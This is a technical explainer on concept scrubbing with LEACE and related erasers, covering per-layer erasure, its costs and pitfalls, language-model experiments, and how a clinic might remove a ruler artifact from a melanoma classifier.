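An engineer who finds the block that rebuilds an artifact can put another eraser after it, but a later block may rebuild the artifact again. Concept scrubbing addresses this by erasing at every layer. *LEACE* introduced the procedure in 2023, along with the eraser of the same name.

For a network with layers f₁ to f_ℓ and a set of inputs labelled for the artifact, the algorithm works as follows:

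1. Compute H₁, the states that enter the first layer. In a language model these are the token embeddings, the vectors that stand for each token before any processing.
2. Fit LEACE on H₁ and the labels, and call the result r₁.
3. Apply r₁ to H₁ immediately.
4. Run the edited states through f₁ to get H₂.
5. Fit a new eraser r₂ on H₂, apply it, run the result through f₂, and continue in this way up to layer ℓ.

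In symbols, each layer's input depends on all earlier edits:

H_{l+1} = f_l(r_l(H_l))

The output is a list of ℓ erasers. When the network processes a new image, it applies each eraser just before the corresponding layer.

If a layer recomputes the artifact from traces such as the size of u, the next eraser removes whatever has become linearly readable. It removes this information from every coordinate of the state, including any that already works as a partial melanoma score. The nonlinear traces remain, so each layer can recompute the artifact again.

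### Why iterative projection removes too much

Elazar and colleagues edited one layer at a time because iterative nullspace projection (INLP) removes too many dimensions to be applied at several layers. In the BERT comparison described earlier, INLP removed 360 dimensions from a layer without fully erasing part of speech, while LEACE removed 17.

Suppose an engineer applies iterative projection or LEACE to the residual stream after each of BERT's 12 layers, and each edit removes new directions. Iterative projection would leave 408 of the embeddings' 768 dimensions in the stream after one layer, 48 after two and none after three. LEACE would leave 768 − 12 × 17 = 564 after all 12. According to the *LEACE* paper, iterative projection at multiple layers of a transformer reduces its output to gibberish.

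Each edit removes only one dimension when the concept is binary, such as whether a ruler is present. ResNet-50 has three blocks with 256 output channels, four with 512, six with 1,024 and three with 2,048. Scrubbing all 16 block outputs would therefore remove at most three dimensions at a width of 256 and six at a width of 1,024.

### Memory and computing time

Fitting an eraser requires only the mean of the states, their covariance matrix and their covariance with the labels. A program can update all three batch by batch and then discard the states. According to *Least-Squares Concept Erasure (LEACE)*, the PyPI page for the inventors' software package, memory use is proportional to d² during fitting and to dk afterwards, where d is the width of the state and k is the number of classes. For LLaMA 7B, a language model from Meta with 4,096 coordinates per state, the covariance matrix has about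 17 million entries and takes up 67 MB at four bytes per entry. The finished eraser for 17 dimensions needs well under 1 MB.

Storing the states is a larger problem. The program can't fit r₂ until r₁ is final, so it can't collect the statistics for all layers in one pass. It can instead store every state at the current layer, edit them all and compute the next layer from them. For about 4.2 million tokens, LLaMA 7B's states at one layer take up 69 GB at four bytes per number. The scrubbing experiments needed up to 500 GB of memory or disk space.

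The alternative is to store no states and rerun the network from the beginning for each new eraser. The program then computes one layer for the first eraser, two for the next, and so on:

1 + 2 + … + ℓ = ℓ(ℓ + 1)/2

LLaMA 7B has 32 blocks, so recomputing takes up to 528 block computations per input instead of 32. For ResNet-50, which has 16 blocks, it takes 136 instead of 16. Recomputing may still be easier for a clinic than storing the states, because image networks hold a state at every location. After an early ResNet-50 block, a standard 224×224 image has 256 channels at 56×56 locations, or about 800,000 numbers. Storing these for 10,000 images takes 32 GB.

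The amount of data used to fit the erasers also matters. The language-model experiments used 2²² tokens, or 1,024 for each coordinate of LLaMA 7B's state. A clinic with 10,000 images has about five for each of the 2,048 channels in the last ResNet-50 blocks. The comparison is rough because tokens from the same text aren't independent, but the clinic's erasers would clearly leave more of the concept in place on new images. Later erasers don't reliably remove this remainder, because it doesn't appear in the images used to fit them.

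### Fitting the erasers in sequence

One could save compute by running the unedited network once, fitting an eraser for every layer from that run, and then applying all the erasers together. *LEACE* warns that this can fail because each edit changes the states that later layers produce.

The two-coordinate example shows how. Recall that a is +1 with the ruler and −1 without it, while |u| is 3 or 1. Suppose the block writes |u| − 2 into a new coordinate v and leaves a alone. In the unedited network, (a, v) is then (1, 1) with the ruler and (−1, −1) without it. An eraser fitted on these states removes only the diagonal direction, along which a and v rise together:

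r(a, v) = ((a − v)/2, (v − a)/2)

This maps both unedited states to (0, 0). But the block computes v from u alone, so if an earlier eraser has already set a to 0, the block produces (0, 1) or (0, −1), neither of which lies on the diagonal.

| Values of (a, v) after the block | With the ruler | Without the ruler |
|---|---|---|
| Unedited network | (1, 1) | (−1, −1) |
| a erased before the block | (0, 1) | (0, −1) |
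| The same, then the eraser fitted on the unedited network | (−0.5, 0.5) | (0.5, −0.5) |
| The same, then an eraser fitted in sequence | (0, 0) | (0, 0) |

After the independently fitted eraser is applied, a probe can still separate the groups perfectly. The eraser also puts the artifact back into a, which the earlier edit had cleared, but with the opposite sign. If the classifier head adds 0.5a to the melanoma score, the ruler originally raised the score by 1 compared with an image without it, and now lowers it by 0.5. Fitting the eraser in sequence uses the states (0, 1) and (0, −1), so the eraser removes v and the ruler no longer affects the score.

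The same calculation works in general. Let δ be the difference between the group means in the unedited network, Σ the covariance matrix there, and δ' the difference once the earlier edits are on. The independently fitted eraser leaves

δ' − δ · (δᵀΣ⁻¹δ') / (δᵀΣ⁻¹δ)

This remainder is zero only if δ' is parallel to δ. (In the example, a and v are always equal in the unedited network, so Σ has no inverse and the pseudoinverse takes its place.) The experiments in *LEACE* use only sequential fitting, so they do not show how large the remainder is in a real network.

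An eraser can also enlarge activations when applied to states unlike those used to fit it. On the fitting data, LEACE cannot increase the variance in any direction, because the edit changes the covariance matrix from W⁺W⁺ to W⁺(I − P)W⁺. This limit does not apply to other data. A clinic can watch for such growth by recording the average length of the states before and after each edit.

Erasers fitted in sequence have to be used together. If the clinic drops the eraser after block 5, it has to refit those after blocks 6 to 16. The same applies if it retrains any part of the network.

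Software does not always handle this automatically. DetoxAI, a toolkit for removing bias from PyTorch models, fits a LEACE eraser for a user-specified layer and attaches it there as a hook. Anyone using it at several layers should check that it collects each layer's states with the earlier hooks active.

### Scrubbing part of speech from LLaMA and Pythia

The main test of concept scrubbing erased part of speech from seven language models: LLaMA with 7, 13 and 30 billion parameters, and Pythia with 160 million, 1.4 billion, 6.9 billion and 12 billion. The researchers took text from the validation part of the Pile, Pythia's training corpus, and from RedPajama, a public reproduction of LLaMA's training corpus. They labelled the words with the text-analysis program spaCy. For each model family, they fitted the erasers on 2²² tokens and measured the loss on another 2²².

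They compared LEACE with two other edits. One was a random control, which projected out a random subspace with as many dimensions as LEACE removes. It used the same subspace at every layer and drew a new one for each batch. The other was spectral attribute removal (SAL), an older method that projects out the directions in which the states covary with the labels. SAL does not adjust for correlations among the coordinates or centre the states first.

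Centring matters when a coordinate has a large average. Suppose a coordinate is 6 in images with the ruler and 4 in images without it. LEACE sets the coordinate to 5 for every image if it is uncorrelated with the other coordinates. SAL sets it to 0, a value that the later layers may never have received in training.

The table gives the loss in bits per byte of text, where lower is better. A loss of b means the model assigns the correct bytes a geometric mean probability of 2⁻ᵇ. The last column gives the loss of a predictor that uses only each token's overall frequency.

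| Model | No edit | Random erasure | LEACE | SAL | Word frequencies only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 7B | 0.69 | 0.69 | 1.73 | 3.24 | 2.90 |
| LLaMA 13B | 0.66 | 0.66 | 1.84 | 3.26 | 2.90 |
| LLaMA 30B | 0.62 | 0.62 | 1.96 | 3.16 | 2.90 |
| Pythia 160M | 0.90 | 0.99 | 2.79 | 3.53 | 2.66 |
| Pythia 1.4B | 0.70 | 0.72 | 2.25 | 3.44 | 2.66 |
| Pythia 6.9B | 0.64 | 0.66 | 3.57 | 4.17 | 2.66 |
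| Pythia 12B | 0.62 | 0.63 | 3.20 | 4.69 | 2.66 |

For LLaMA 7B, the average probability of the correct byte fell from 62% to 30% with LEACE and to 11% with SAL. Random erasure made no measurable difference. *LEACE* presents these results as strong evidence that language models rely heavily on linearly encoded part-of-speech information.

### How much of the loss is collateral damage

Part of the increase must have another cause. After LEACE, every Pythia model except the 1.4B did worse than a predictor based only on word frequencies, which uses no information from the context. A model that had lost only part-of-speech information could at least match that predictor by ignoring the context and predicting words by their frequency.

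Comparing the loss with the baseline gives a lower limit on the collateral damage. Pythia 6.9B's loss rose by 2.93 bits, from 0.64 to 3.57. Losing all information from the context would raise it at most to the baseline of 2.66, an increase of 2.02 bits. The other 0.91 bits cannot come from missing information. They probably arise because the frozen later layers receive states unlike those in training and produce confident wrong predictions. The same calculation gives at least 0.54 bits for Pythia 12B and 0.13 for Pythia 160M. It gives no lower limit for Pythia 1.4B or the LLaMA models, whose losses stayed below the baseline, but the same kind of damage may have occurred in them too.

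SAL raised the loss of all seven models above the baseline. On LLaMA 7B, the increase was 2.55 bits, compared with 1.04 for LEACE, although both methods aim to erase the same linear information. The paper concludes that using SAL alone would have overestimated how much the models depend on part of speech. By the same reasoning, an even gentler erasure method might lower the estimate further.

The random control provides little evidence on this question, because the researchers did not scale it to move the states as far as LEACE does. If it removed 17 dimensions, as LEACE did in BERT, it removed on average 2.2% of the variance in Pythia 160M, whose states have 768 coordinates, but only 0.3% in Pythia 12B, whose states have 5,120. This is consistent with the loss increasing by 0.09 bits in Pythia 160M and 0.01 bits in Pythia 12B.

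Among the LLaMA models, the increase grew with size, from 1.04 bits at 7B to 1.34 at 30B. But LLaMA 30B has 60 scrubbed blocks and LLaMA 7B has 32, so small disturbances have more opportunity to add up in the larger model. The trend therefore does not show that larger models depend more on part of speech.

A clinic that scrubs the ruler from its melanoma classifier would face the same ambiguity. If accuracy falls, the classifier may have relied on the ruler, or the erasers may have disturbed features of the lesions. Testing on images that never contained a ruler helps to separate these explanations, because a drop there can't come from losing a ruler that helped. But the classifier could still have used the absence of a ruler as a sign that a lesion was harmless, and losing that cue could also lower accuracy, so the clinic should check melanomas and harmless lesions separately.

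### Scrubbing a narrower concept

Part of speech is a broad concept, and *LEACE* called for tests on much narrower ones. Kumon and Yanaka (2025), in *Analyzing the Inner Workings of Transformers in Compositional Generalization*, ran such a test on a transformer with three encoder and three decoder layers. They trained it from scratch on 80,000 artificial English sentences, either to translate them into Japanese or to convert them into logical formulas.

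In the training sentences, phrases such as "on the table" always described a direct object, as in "The child broke a cup on the table." In one set of test sentences, these phrases described the subject instead, and the trained model got almost none of them right. Kumon and Yanaka then used half of these test sentences to search for a subnetwork (the part of the model left after some weights are set to zero) that could handle them. On the other half, the subnetwork translated 57.0% correctly and converted 12.4% into the right formula.

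They scrubbed different pieces of grammatical information from this subnetwork. When they erased the beginnings and ends of all phrases, its accuracy fell to almost zero. When they erased only the boundaries of phrases that involved a described direct object, its accuracy rose considerably, especially for the formulas. They infer that the subnetwork had overfitted to the pattern in the training sentences. The clinic wants to use scrubbing for a similar purpose, to remove a regularity that held in the training data but causes errors elsewhere. However, the model was tiny and the sentences were artificial, so the result may not carry over to a large image classifier.

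Kumon and Yanaka also checked whether the erasure damaged other information. They trained a linear classifier on the last encoder layer to translate single content words, which requires no grammar, and counted the sentences in which it translated every content word correctly.

| Model | No edit | Phrase boundaries scrubbed | Grammatical relations scrubbed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full model | 90.1% | 88.8% | 90.0% |
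| Subnetwork for described indirect objects | 87.9% | 83.8% | 89.3% |
| Subnetwork for described subjects | 88.0% | 81.2% | 88.2% |

Most of the information about individual words survived. This looks much better than the Pythia results, but the two tests measure different things. A separate classifier tests what the states still contain, while a frozen language model's loss also depends on whether its later layers can use those states. The small model also had far fewer layers in which disturbances could build up.

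### Where the experiments placed their edits

In its summary of *LEACE*, the research group EleutherAI describes concept scrubbing as erasing information from every hidden layer. The experiments on LLaMA and Pythia did something narrower, because they edited each block's input only after normalisation. If the edits cover every branch, a block then computes

h_{k+1} = h_k + F_k(r_k(N(h_k)))

where N is the normalisation and F_k stands for the rest of the branch. The skip connection still carries the unedited h_k. In the algorithm as printed, by contrast, the edited states replace H_l before the layer runs. If H_l is the residual sum, this edits the skip connection's copy too.

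Attention and the feed-forward branch each have their own normalisation. The edit is described as acting on the block's input, so it is also unclear whether both normalised states received an eraser.

By the published description, the experiments also did not scrub the final state before the output layer turned it into word predictions. The algorithm fits its last eraser on the input of layer ℓ and then computes that layer's output without editing it. The paper also describes the edits as acting on the inputs of transformer layers, which do not include the output layer.

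The software's PyPI description lists separate scrubbing code for LLaMA and for GPT-NeoX, the architecture that Pythia uses, but doesn't mention an eraser for the final normalisation. Engineers who use this code should check whether it attaches one there.

Leaving normalisation aside, suppose every branch receives scrubbed input but the skip connection does not. The block's branch receives (0, u) and still writes |u| − 2 into v, while the skip connection keeps a at ±1. The sum is (1, 1) with the ruler and (−1, −1) without it, as in the unedited network. The next eraser removes this difference from the next branch's input, but the difference remains in the sum. A head that adds 0.5a to the melanoma score therefore still adds 0.5 with the ruler and subtracts 0.5 without it.

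In a language model, the embedding of the current word travels along the same route, and the word usually determines its part of speech. The output layer can use this information to predict the next word even if no branch can access it. The reported losses therefore come from models whose branches had lost linear access to part of speech, at least at the edited inputs, while the output layer kept it.

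An eraser directly after the final normalisation would close this route. The output layer is linear, so if nouns and verbs have equal means in its input, each word in the vocabulary would receive the same average score (before conversion to a probability) after nouns as after verbs. Since nouns and verbs tend to precede different words, this would probably raise the loss further, but the experiments do not measure by how much.

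Editing the residual sum at every block would also block this route, but more information would be lost. When LEACE edits a branch's input, it removes 17 dimensions from what that branch receives and none from the stream, whereas losses from editing the sum can accumulate. Over the 32 blocks of LLaMA 7B, the embeddings' contribution to the stream could lose up to 544 of its 4,096 dimensions. A single final eraser avoids most of this loss, but earlier branches can still use the artifact unless they have their own erasers.

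Erasing the presence of a ruler removes only one dimension per edit, so the clinic can reasonably edit the residual sums. In a ResNet-50, it would fit an eraser after the final ReLU of every block, including the last, block 16, and at all image locations. Only averaging over locations and a linear layer follow the last edit, so on the images used for fitting, the average melanoma score would be the same for those with a ruler as for those without. This holds even if rulers accompany melanomas more often than harmless lesions, in which case the edit also removes some of the real difference between the two.

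## What each choice of layers leaves behind, and what it costs

The clinic can place an eraser after any or all of the 16 blocks in its ResNet-50. Suppose each eraser acts on the sum and at all image locations, so that nothing bypasses it. The choices then differ in how many later layers can recompute the artifact and how much information about the lesion the erasers remove.

| Layers edited | Route that stays open | What remains readable | Useful content lost | When to prefer it |
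|---|---|---|---|---|
| One middle layer | Recomputation in every later block | Often most of the artifact, a few blocks later | Usually little | The artifact is easiest to isolate there, and an output test confirms that its effect has fallen |
| Last hidden layer, before a linear head | None, because only the head follows | Nonlinear traces, and differences within each class | Lesion features that are more common in images with the artifact | The network ends in a linear head, and nothing else uses its hidden states |
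| A chosen set | Recomputation between the edits, and after the last one if layers follow it | The artifact at the layers in between, and nonlinear traces everywhere | More than with one edit, depending on the number of layers | One late edit is not enough, and tests have identified the blocks that matter |
| Every layer | Recomputation inside each block, until the next eraser | Nonlinear traces | The most, because small losses add up | Other software uses the states of several layers, or many blocks rebuild the artifact |

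For a classifier that ends in a linear head, the last hidden layer is the best place to start. The other choices make sense when measurements show that one edit there is not enough.

### One middle layer

After an edit in the middle of the network, every later block can recompute the artifact. In BERT, later layers restored most of the readable part-of-speech information after early edits.

*LEACE* also reports single-layer edits to BERT, in which the researchers erased 18 part-of-speech tags at one layer at a time and let the remaining layers run. Word prediction changed only mildly when they edited layers before about the eighth, and it worsened most when they edited layer 11. They conclude that part of speech affects the predictions mainly at layer 11. But recomputation could produce the same pattern, because an early edit leaves more layers to restore what it removed. If an early edit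 barely lowers the clinic's accuracy, the edit may have had no lasting effect.

P-ClArC, the projection that Anders and colleagues inserted into VGG-16, also edits the network at one layer. Delzer and Bender compared it with four other correction methods on ResNet-18, a smaller residual network, using five image datasets. In one, each hospital's colour cast predicts whether a tissue sample contains cancer, and in another, a watermark predicts whether a person is smiling. The researchers tuned the choice of layer for the projection and used validation images to decide how long to fine-tune the network afterwards.

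Methods that use explanations of the network's decisions, including P-ClArC, generally outperformed the two baselines that don't. Counterfactual knowledge distillation, which doesn't require choosing a layer to edit, was the most consistent. It generates copies of training images in which only the artifact has changed and trains the network on them with the original class labels.

Choosing the layer for P-ClArC was difficult because Delzer and Bender deliberately kept the data scarce. Four of the five datasets had only 1,000 images for training and validation. The rarest combination of class and artifact had eight training and two validation images. They selected models by average group accuracy, the mean of the accuracies in the four combinations of class and artifact. A single validation image in the rarest group therefore changes that group's accuracy by 50 percentage points and the average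 by 12.5. An edited model that classifies only half of such images correctly has a one-in-four chance of getting both validation images right. Delzer and Bender conclude that this shortage makes model selection and tuning unreliable.

The clinic should therefore collect enough images of harmless lesions with rulers and melanomas without them before it compares edit sites. With 100 images in a group, the standard error of that group's accuracy is at most 5 percentage points.

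P-ClArC also applies the same projection to every class. A feature that is an artifact for one class can be real evidence for another, and the projection removes it from both.

### The last hidden layer before a linear head

Only the head follows the last hidden state, so no later layer can recompute the artifact. If the eraser makes the group means equal, the average score is the same with and without the artifact, whatever the head's weights are.

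Experiments also need the least storage and computation here. ResNet-50 averages over image locations before its head, which leaves 2,048 numbers per image. The states of 10,000 images take up 82 MB, compared with 32 GB after an early block. The clinic can test a new eraser without running the rest of the network again. The number of images still limits how well the eraser works on new ones, as the earlier calculation for 2,048 channels showed.

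In *LEACE*'s 2023 biography experiment, erasing gender from BERT's last hidden state lowered the difference in true positive rates between women and men from 0.198 to 0.084, and accuracy from 79.3% to 77.3%. The correlation between a profession's share of women and its difference in true positive rates fell from 0.867 to 0.392. Refitting the classifier recovered 0.8 points of accuracy but raised the difference in true positive rates to 0.158. A clinic that retrains its classifier head after the edit should therefore measure the ruler's effect again.

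The edit can distort the scores within a class. For example, suppose half of the images contain a ruler, and 60% of those show a melanoma, compared with 20% of the others. Let m be 1 for a melanoma and 0 for a harmless lesion, and let r be 1 with a ruler and 0 without. Suppose also that the last hidden state contains m and r, and the head computes the score 2m + r.

The average score is 2.2 with a ruler and 0.4 without. Of this difference of 1.8, the ruler itself causes 1, and the higher share of melanomas accounts for the other 0.8. LEACE removes all of it. The edit sets r to 0.5 for every image and replaces m with

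m' = m − 0.4(r − 0.5)

| Lesion | Score before the edit, with and without a ruler | Score after the edit, with and without a ruler |
|---|---|---|
| Melanoma | 3 and 2 | 2.1 and 2.9 |
| Harmless | 1 and 0 | 0.1 and 0.9 |

Both groups now have an average score of 1.3. But for any given lesion, a ruler that used to raise the score by 1 now lowers it by 0.8. If doctors place rulers next to lesions that worry them, this error makes the classifier less likely to flag those lesions.

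The clinic can avoid this by weighting the images used to fit the eraser so that melanomas are equally common with and without rulers. The mean of m is then the same in both groups, the edit changes only r, and the score becomes 2m + 0.5. Delzer and Bender advise computing the artifact's direction within a single class for the same reason. On the clinic's ordinary mix of images, a probe would still predict the ruler better than chance, because melanomas remain more common in images with rulers. The clinic should accept this remaining predictability, since removing it would erase part of the diagnosis.

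A late edit can also miss an artifact whose effect depends on the lesion. Let r be +1 with a ruler and −1 without, let b be +1 for a dark lesion and −1 for a light one, and suppose dark and light lesions are equally common in both groups. If an earlier layer computed the product r·b and the head adds half of it to the score, a ruler raises the score of every dark lesion by 1 and lowers that of every light lesion by 1. The average of r·b is zero both with and without a ruler, so LEACE does not remove it at the last hidden layer. Erasing r before the multiplication would have made the product zero. If the differences in the output test after a late edit are large in absolute value but average near zero, the clinic also needs an earlier edit.

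The guarantee also does not extend beyond the classifier's score. According to *LEACE*, a multiclass classifier's probabilities can reveal the erased information again if a second classifier uses them as input. For example, a clinic that passes its classifier's probabilities to separate triage software should test that software's output too.

### A chosen set of layers

Editing several layers limits how far the artifact can spread between edits, but someone has to choose the layers. Klochkov, Ton and colleagues (2023), in *Deep Concept Removal*, propose a rule for this. Their method works during training, so it changes the network's weights instead of inserting an edit into a finished network. At each chosen layer k, a linear classifier learns to detect the unwanted concept. The training loss includes the squared length of its weight vector v_k:

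loss = classification loss + γ(|v₁|² + |v₂|² + …)

γ sets the strength of the penalty. A large weight in v_k means that the corresponding unit helps to detect the concept, so the penalty pushes the network to remove that information. The network could shorten v_k without removing any information by making all its activations larger. The researchers prevent this with batch normalisation, which keeps the activations at a standard scale.

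The researchers tested the method on handwritten digits with striped backgrounds. The angle of the stripes depended on the digit, so a network could classify the images by angle alone. The test digits had no stripes. In two plain convolutional networks, penalising only the last hidden layer gave accuracies of up to 98%. With the same penalty, a third network reached only 84%. Its middle layers were much wider than its last hidden layer, and when the researchers also penalised the widest one, accuracy rose to around 98%.

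From this, Klochkov and colleagues derived their rule, which is to penalise most of the layers that precede a contraction, meaning layers with many more output values than the next layer. They speculate that a contraction mixes the concept with useful features, so removing the concept afterwards also damages those features.

They then tried many combinations of layers in a 14-layer residual network, where six of the layers precede a contraction. The table groups the 15 reported combinations by how many of these six layers they include.

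| Layers before a contraction in the set | Number of sets | Accuracy on digits without stripes |
|---|---|---|
| Four or more | 5 | 86.1% to 95.6% |
| Two or three | 5 | 49.8% to 79.8% |
| None or one | 5 | 19.7% to 47.0% |

(The paper lists these figures as training accuracies, but its headings for training and test accuracy appear to be swapped, because the accompanying text describes networks that fit the striped digits and fail on the plain ones.)

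The choice of layers mattered more than their number. One set of five layers reached only 57.7%, while a set of four reached 90.6%. However, the evidence for the rule is weaker than it looks in the table, because all five of the best sets include the last hidden layer and only one of the other ten does. Part of their advantage may come from that layer alone. The networks with the best sets were also less accurate on the striped digits. They classified 90.5% to 94.4% of them correctly, while most of the networks that relied on the stripes classified all of them correctly.

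In a frozen classifier, the rule can at least provide a shortlist. The output of ResNet-50's blocks shrinks at four points:

- After block 3, from 802,816 values to 401,408.
- After block 7, from 401,408 to 200,704.
- After block 13, from 200,704 to 100,352.
- After block 16, from 100,352 to 2,048, when the network averages over locations.

The clinic could fit four erasers there instead of 16. If it reruns the network for each eraser instead of storing the states, fitting them takes 39 block computations per image instead of 136. The branches inside the blocks also contract, but an edit there would not remove the information carried by the skip connection. Klochkov and colleagues did not test their rule on frozen networks, so the clinic should compare these four sites with the blocks it identifies from its own measurements.

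Rupa and Andy also use training to intervene at several depths. Their method, probe-geometry alignment, fits a probe for the memorisation signature at each chosen depth, then trains the model until a memorised passage and its paraphrase have similar projections onto each probe's direction. They refit the probes regularly because these directions shift as the model changes.

In Mistral-7B, a 32-layer language model, they constrained depths 16, 20, 24, 28 and 32. The corrected probe accuracy at these depths fell from between 0.988 and 1.000 to between 0.500 and 0.714. It was still 0.881 at the most readable unconstrained depth.

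This does not prove that layers between the constrained depths recomputed the signature. In the original model the signature was strongest at depth 11, before the first constraint, so the 0.881 may come from a layer that the training had little reason to change. The test also used only five pairs of passages. If a useless probe got each pair right or wrong at random, its corrected accuracy would average 0.69 and would reach at least 0.8 in 37.5% of cases. The signature clearly weakens at the constrained depths, but the test is too small to show exactly how much remains at the other depth.

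The training lowered the log-probability of the memorised passages by 2.63 nats per token, but it also lowered that of other text by 0.72 nats per token. On average, the model therefore gave each token of other text slightly less than half its former probability.

Constraining every depth can still leave information at other token positions. In Pythia-70M, Rupa and Andy constrained all six depths, but only at the last token. A new linear probe on the states averaged over all tokens was still 91.4% to 95.5% accurate at depths 3 to 5. When they trained the model with the constraint on these averages instead, the linear probe's accuracy fell to between 54.8% and 56.8%. The best nonlinear classifiers still reached 70.2% to 78.9% at those depths, and the signature was readable at depth 6 with 92.9% accuracy. Unlike LEACE, a training penalty only discourages a difference between the groups.

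Rupa and Andy also tested a version without training, which projects four probe directions out of each of the last three depths of Pythia-70M. Accuracy on five standard benchmarks changed by at most 2.9 points, and by 0.19 points on average. This is weak evidence about how much content was lost, because the unedited model was already close to chance on several of the benchmarks, scoring 26.6% on one with four answer options. Accuracy could fall much further in a melanoma classifier that starts out highly accurate.

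### Every layer

Scrubbing every layer gives the linear head the same guarantee as one eraser at the last hidden layer, since the group means are equal at the head's input in both cases. The earlier erasers matter because they stop the branches from using the artifact while it is still linearly readable, as in the example with dark and light lesions.

Kumon and Yanaka tested what linear probes could still detect after scrubbing grammatical information from their small translation model. They trained the probes on the last layer of the encoder, which processes the English sentence. In almost every condition, the probes labelled every word correctly in 0% of test sentences. The exceptions were 9.7% after scrubbing all grammatical relations, and 1.3% after scrubbing only the relations around phrases such as "on the table".

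This measure is strict and can hide much of the information that remains. If a sentence has eight words and the probe's errors on them are independent, a probe that labels each word correctly 75% of the time gets the whole sentence right 10% of the time, and one that is right on 50% of words does so only 0.4% of the time. Comparing per-word accuracy with the majority rate would show how much information had survived.

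Kumon and Yanaka conclude that nonlinearly encoded features should have a negligible effect. Their linear probes can't support this conclusion because they don't detect such features. The subnetworks' near-zero accuracy after the researchers scrubbed phrase boundaries is better evidence, because any remaining nonlinear traces were not enough for the task. But when the researchers scrubbed all grammatical relations, the subnetworks could still translate some sentences.

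Scrubbing can also destroy useful content, as the losses of the Pythia models showed. For the clinic, the main risk is that the erasers repeatedly remove part of the diagnosis. In the melanoma example, LEACE turned m into m', which is 0.8 or 1.2 for melanomas and −0.2 or 0.2 for harmless lesions. A later block can recover m exactly by checking whether m' is above 0.5. The recovered diagnosis is correct, but it makes the ruler linearly predictable again, because 60% of the images with a ruler show melanomas and only 20% of the others do. The next eraser would then subtract part of the diagnosis again. Balancing melanomas across images with and without a ruler when fitting each eraser prevents this. The recovery test should use the same balance, because otherwise it would count a correct diagnosis as a return of the artifact.

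### What nonlinear erasers add

None of these layer choices removes the nonlinear traces that LEACE leaves in the states. Avitan and colleagues measured the size of these traces in 13 language models with 0.5 to 27 billion parameters. They erased one of three concepts from the states halfway through each model: a person's gender, the safety of a response, or sycophancy, the tendency to agree with the user. They then trained a small neural network to predict the concept from the edited states.

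After LEACE, this nonlinear probe was still about 18 points more accurate on average than always guessing the most common label. Linear methods were enough to remove sycophancy, but gender was the hardest to remove because it correlates strongly with profession, which the edit was supposed to preserve.

MANCE, their own method, reduces these traces in small, repeated steps. It trains a nonlinear probe and computes which direction to move each state to make the concept harder to predict. It then finds similar unedited states and keeps only the part of that movement along the directions in which those states vary. This is meant to keep the edited states similar to ones the model normally produces. The method trains a new probe every eight rounds.

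The table shows how far the probe's accuracy remains above the majority rate. There are 39 settings, one for each combination of model and concept. Each average includes only the settings in which the edit kept the loss of accuracy on another concept, such as profession, within a limit.

| Method | Advantage with a limit of 1 point | Settings within the limit | Advantage with a limit of 5 points | Settings within the limit |
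|---|---|---|---|---|
| LEACE | 18.3 points | 38 | 18.6 points | 39 |
| LEACE and covariance matching | 9.6 points | 30 | 8.9 points | 38 |
| LEACE and MANCE | 1.4 points | 38 | 0.7 points | 39 |
| LEACE, covariance matching and MANCE | 1.6 points | 33 | 0.0 points | 38 |

Matching the main difference between the groups' covariances roughly halves what LEACE leaves and requires only one more projection. MANCE removes most of the rest. Its restriction to directions in which natural states vary is important, because a comparable method without it left 6 to 10 points and exceeded the 1-point limit in 19 of the 39 settings.

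The traces were smaller in images. Avitan and colleagues erased 40 facial attributes, such as glasses or a beard, from the final states of CLIP, a model trained on images and their captions. LEACE and two other earlier methods left 4 to 7 points. But each experiment used only 1,200 training images, so the probes may have missed information that they would find with more images. Attributes closely tied to others were again harder to remove. When the researchers had to preserve the five most strongly correlated attributes, the full version of MANCE stayed within a limit of 1 point for 19 of the 40 attributes and within 3 points for 34.

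MANCE takes about eight minutes to erase gender on a current data-centre processor, while LEACE takes a few seconds. MANCE also takes more computation to run, because in every round it has to search a stored collection of unedited states and analyse the nearest ones, while LEACE applies one fixed matrix and a shift to each new state. For the clinic, the most practical place for an eraser like MANCE is the last hidden layer, which has only one state per image. It could remove terms there like r·b, which change individual scores but not the average.

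Avitan and colleagues probed the edited states but did not feed them back into the rest of the model. They therefore did not test whether later layers would recompute the concept after an edit halfway through, or how well those layers would work with states changed by many small edits. They also did not apply MANCE at every layer. A clinic that wants to use it before the last hidden layer would have to run both the recovery test and the output test itself.
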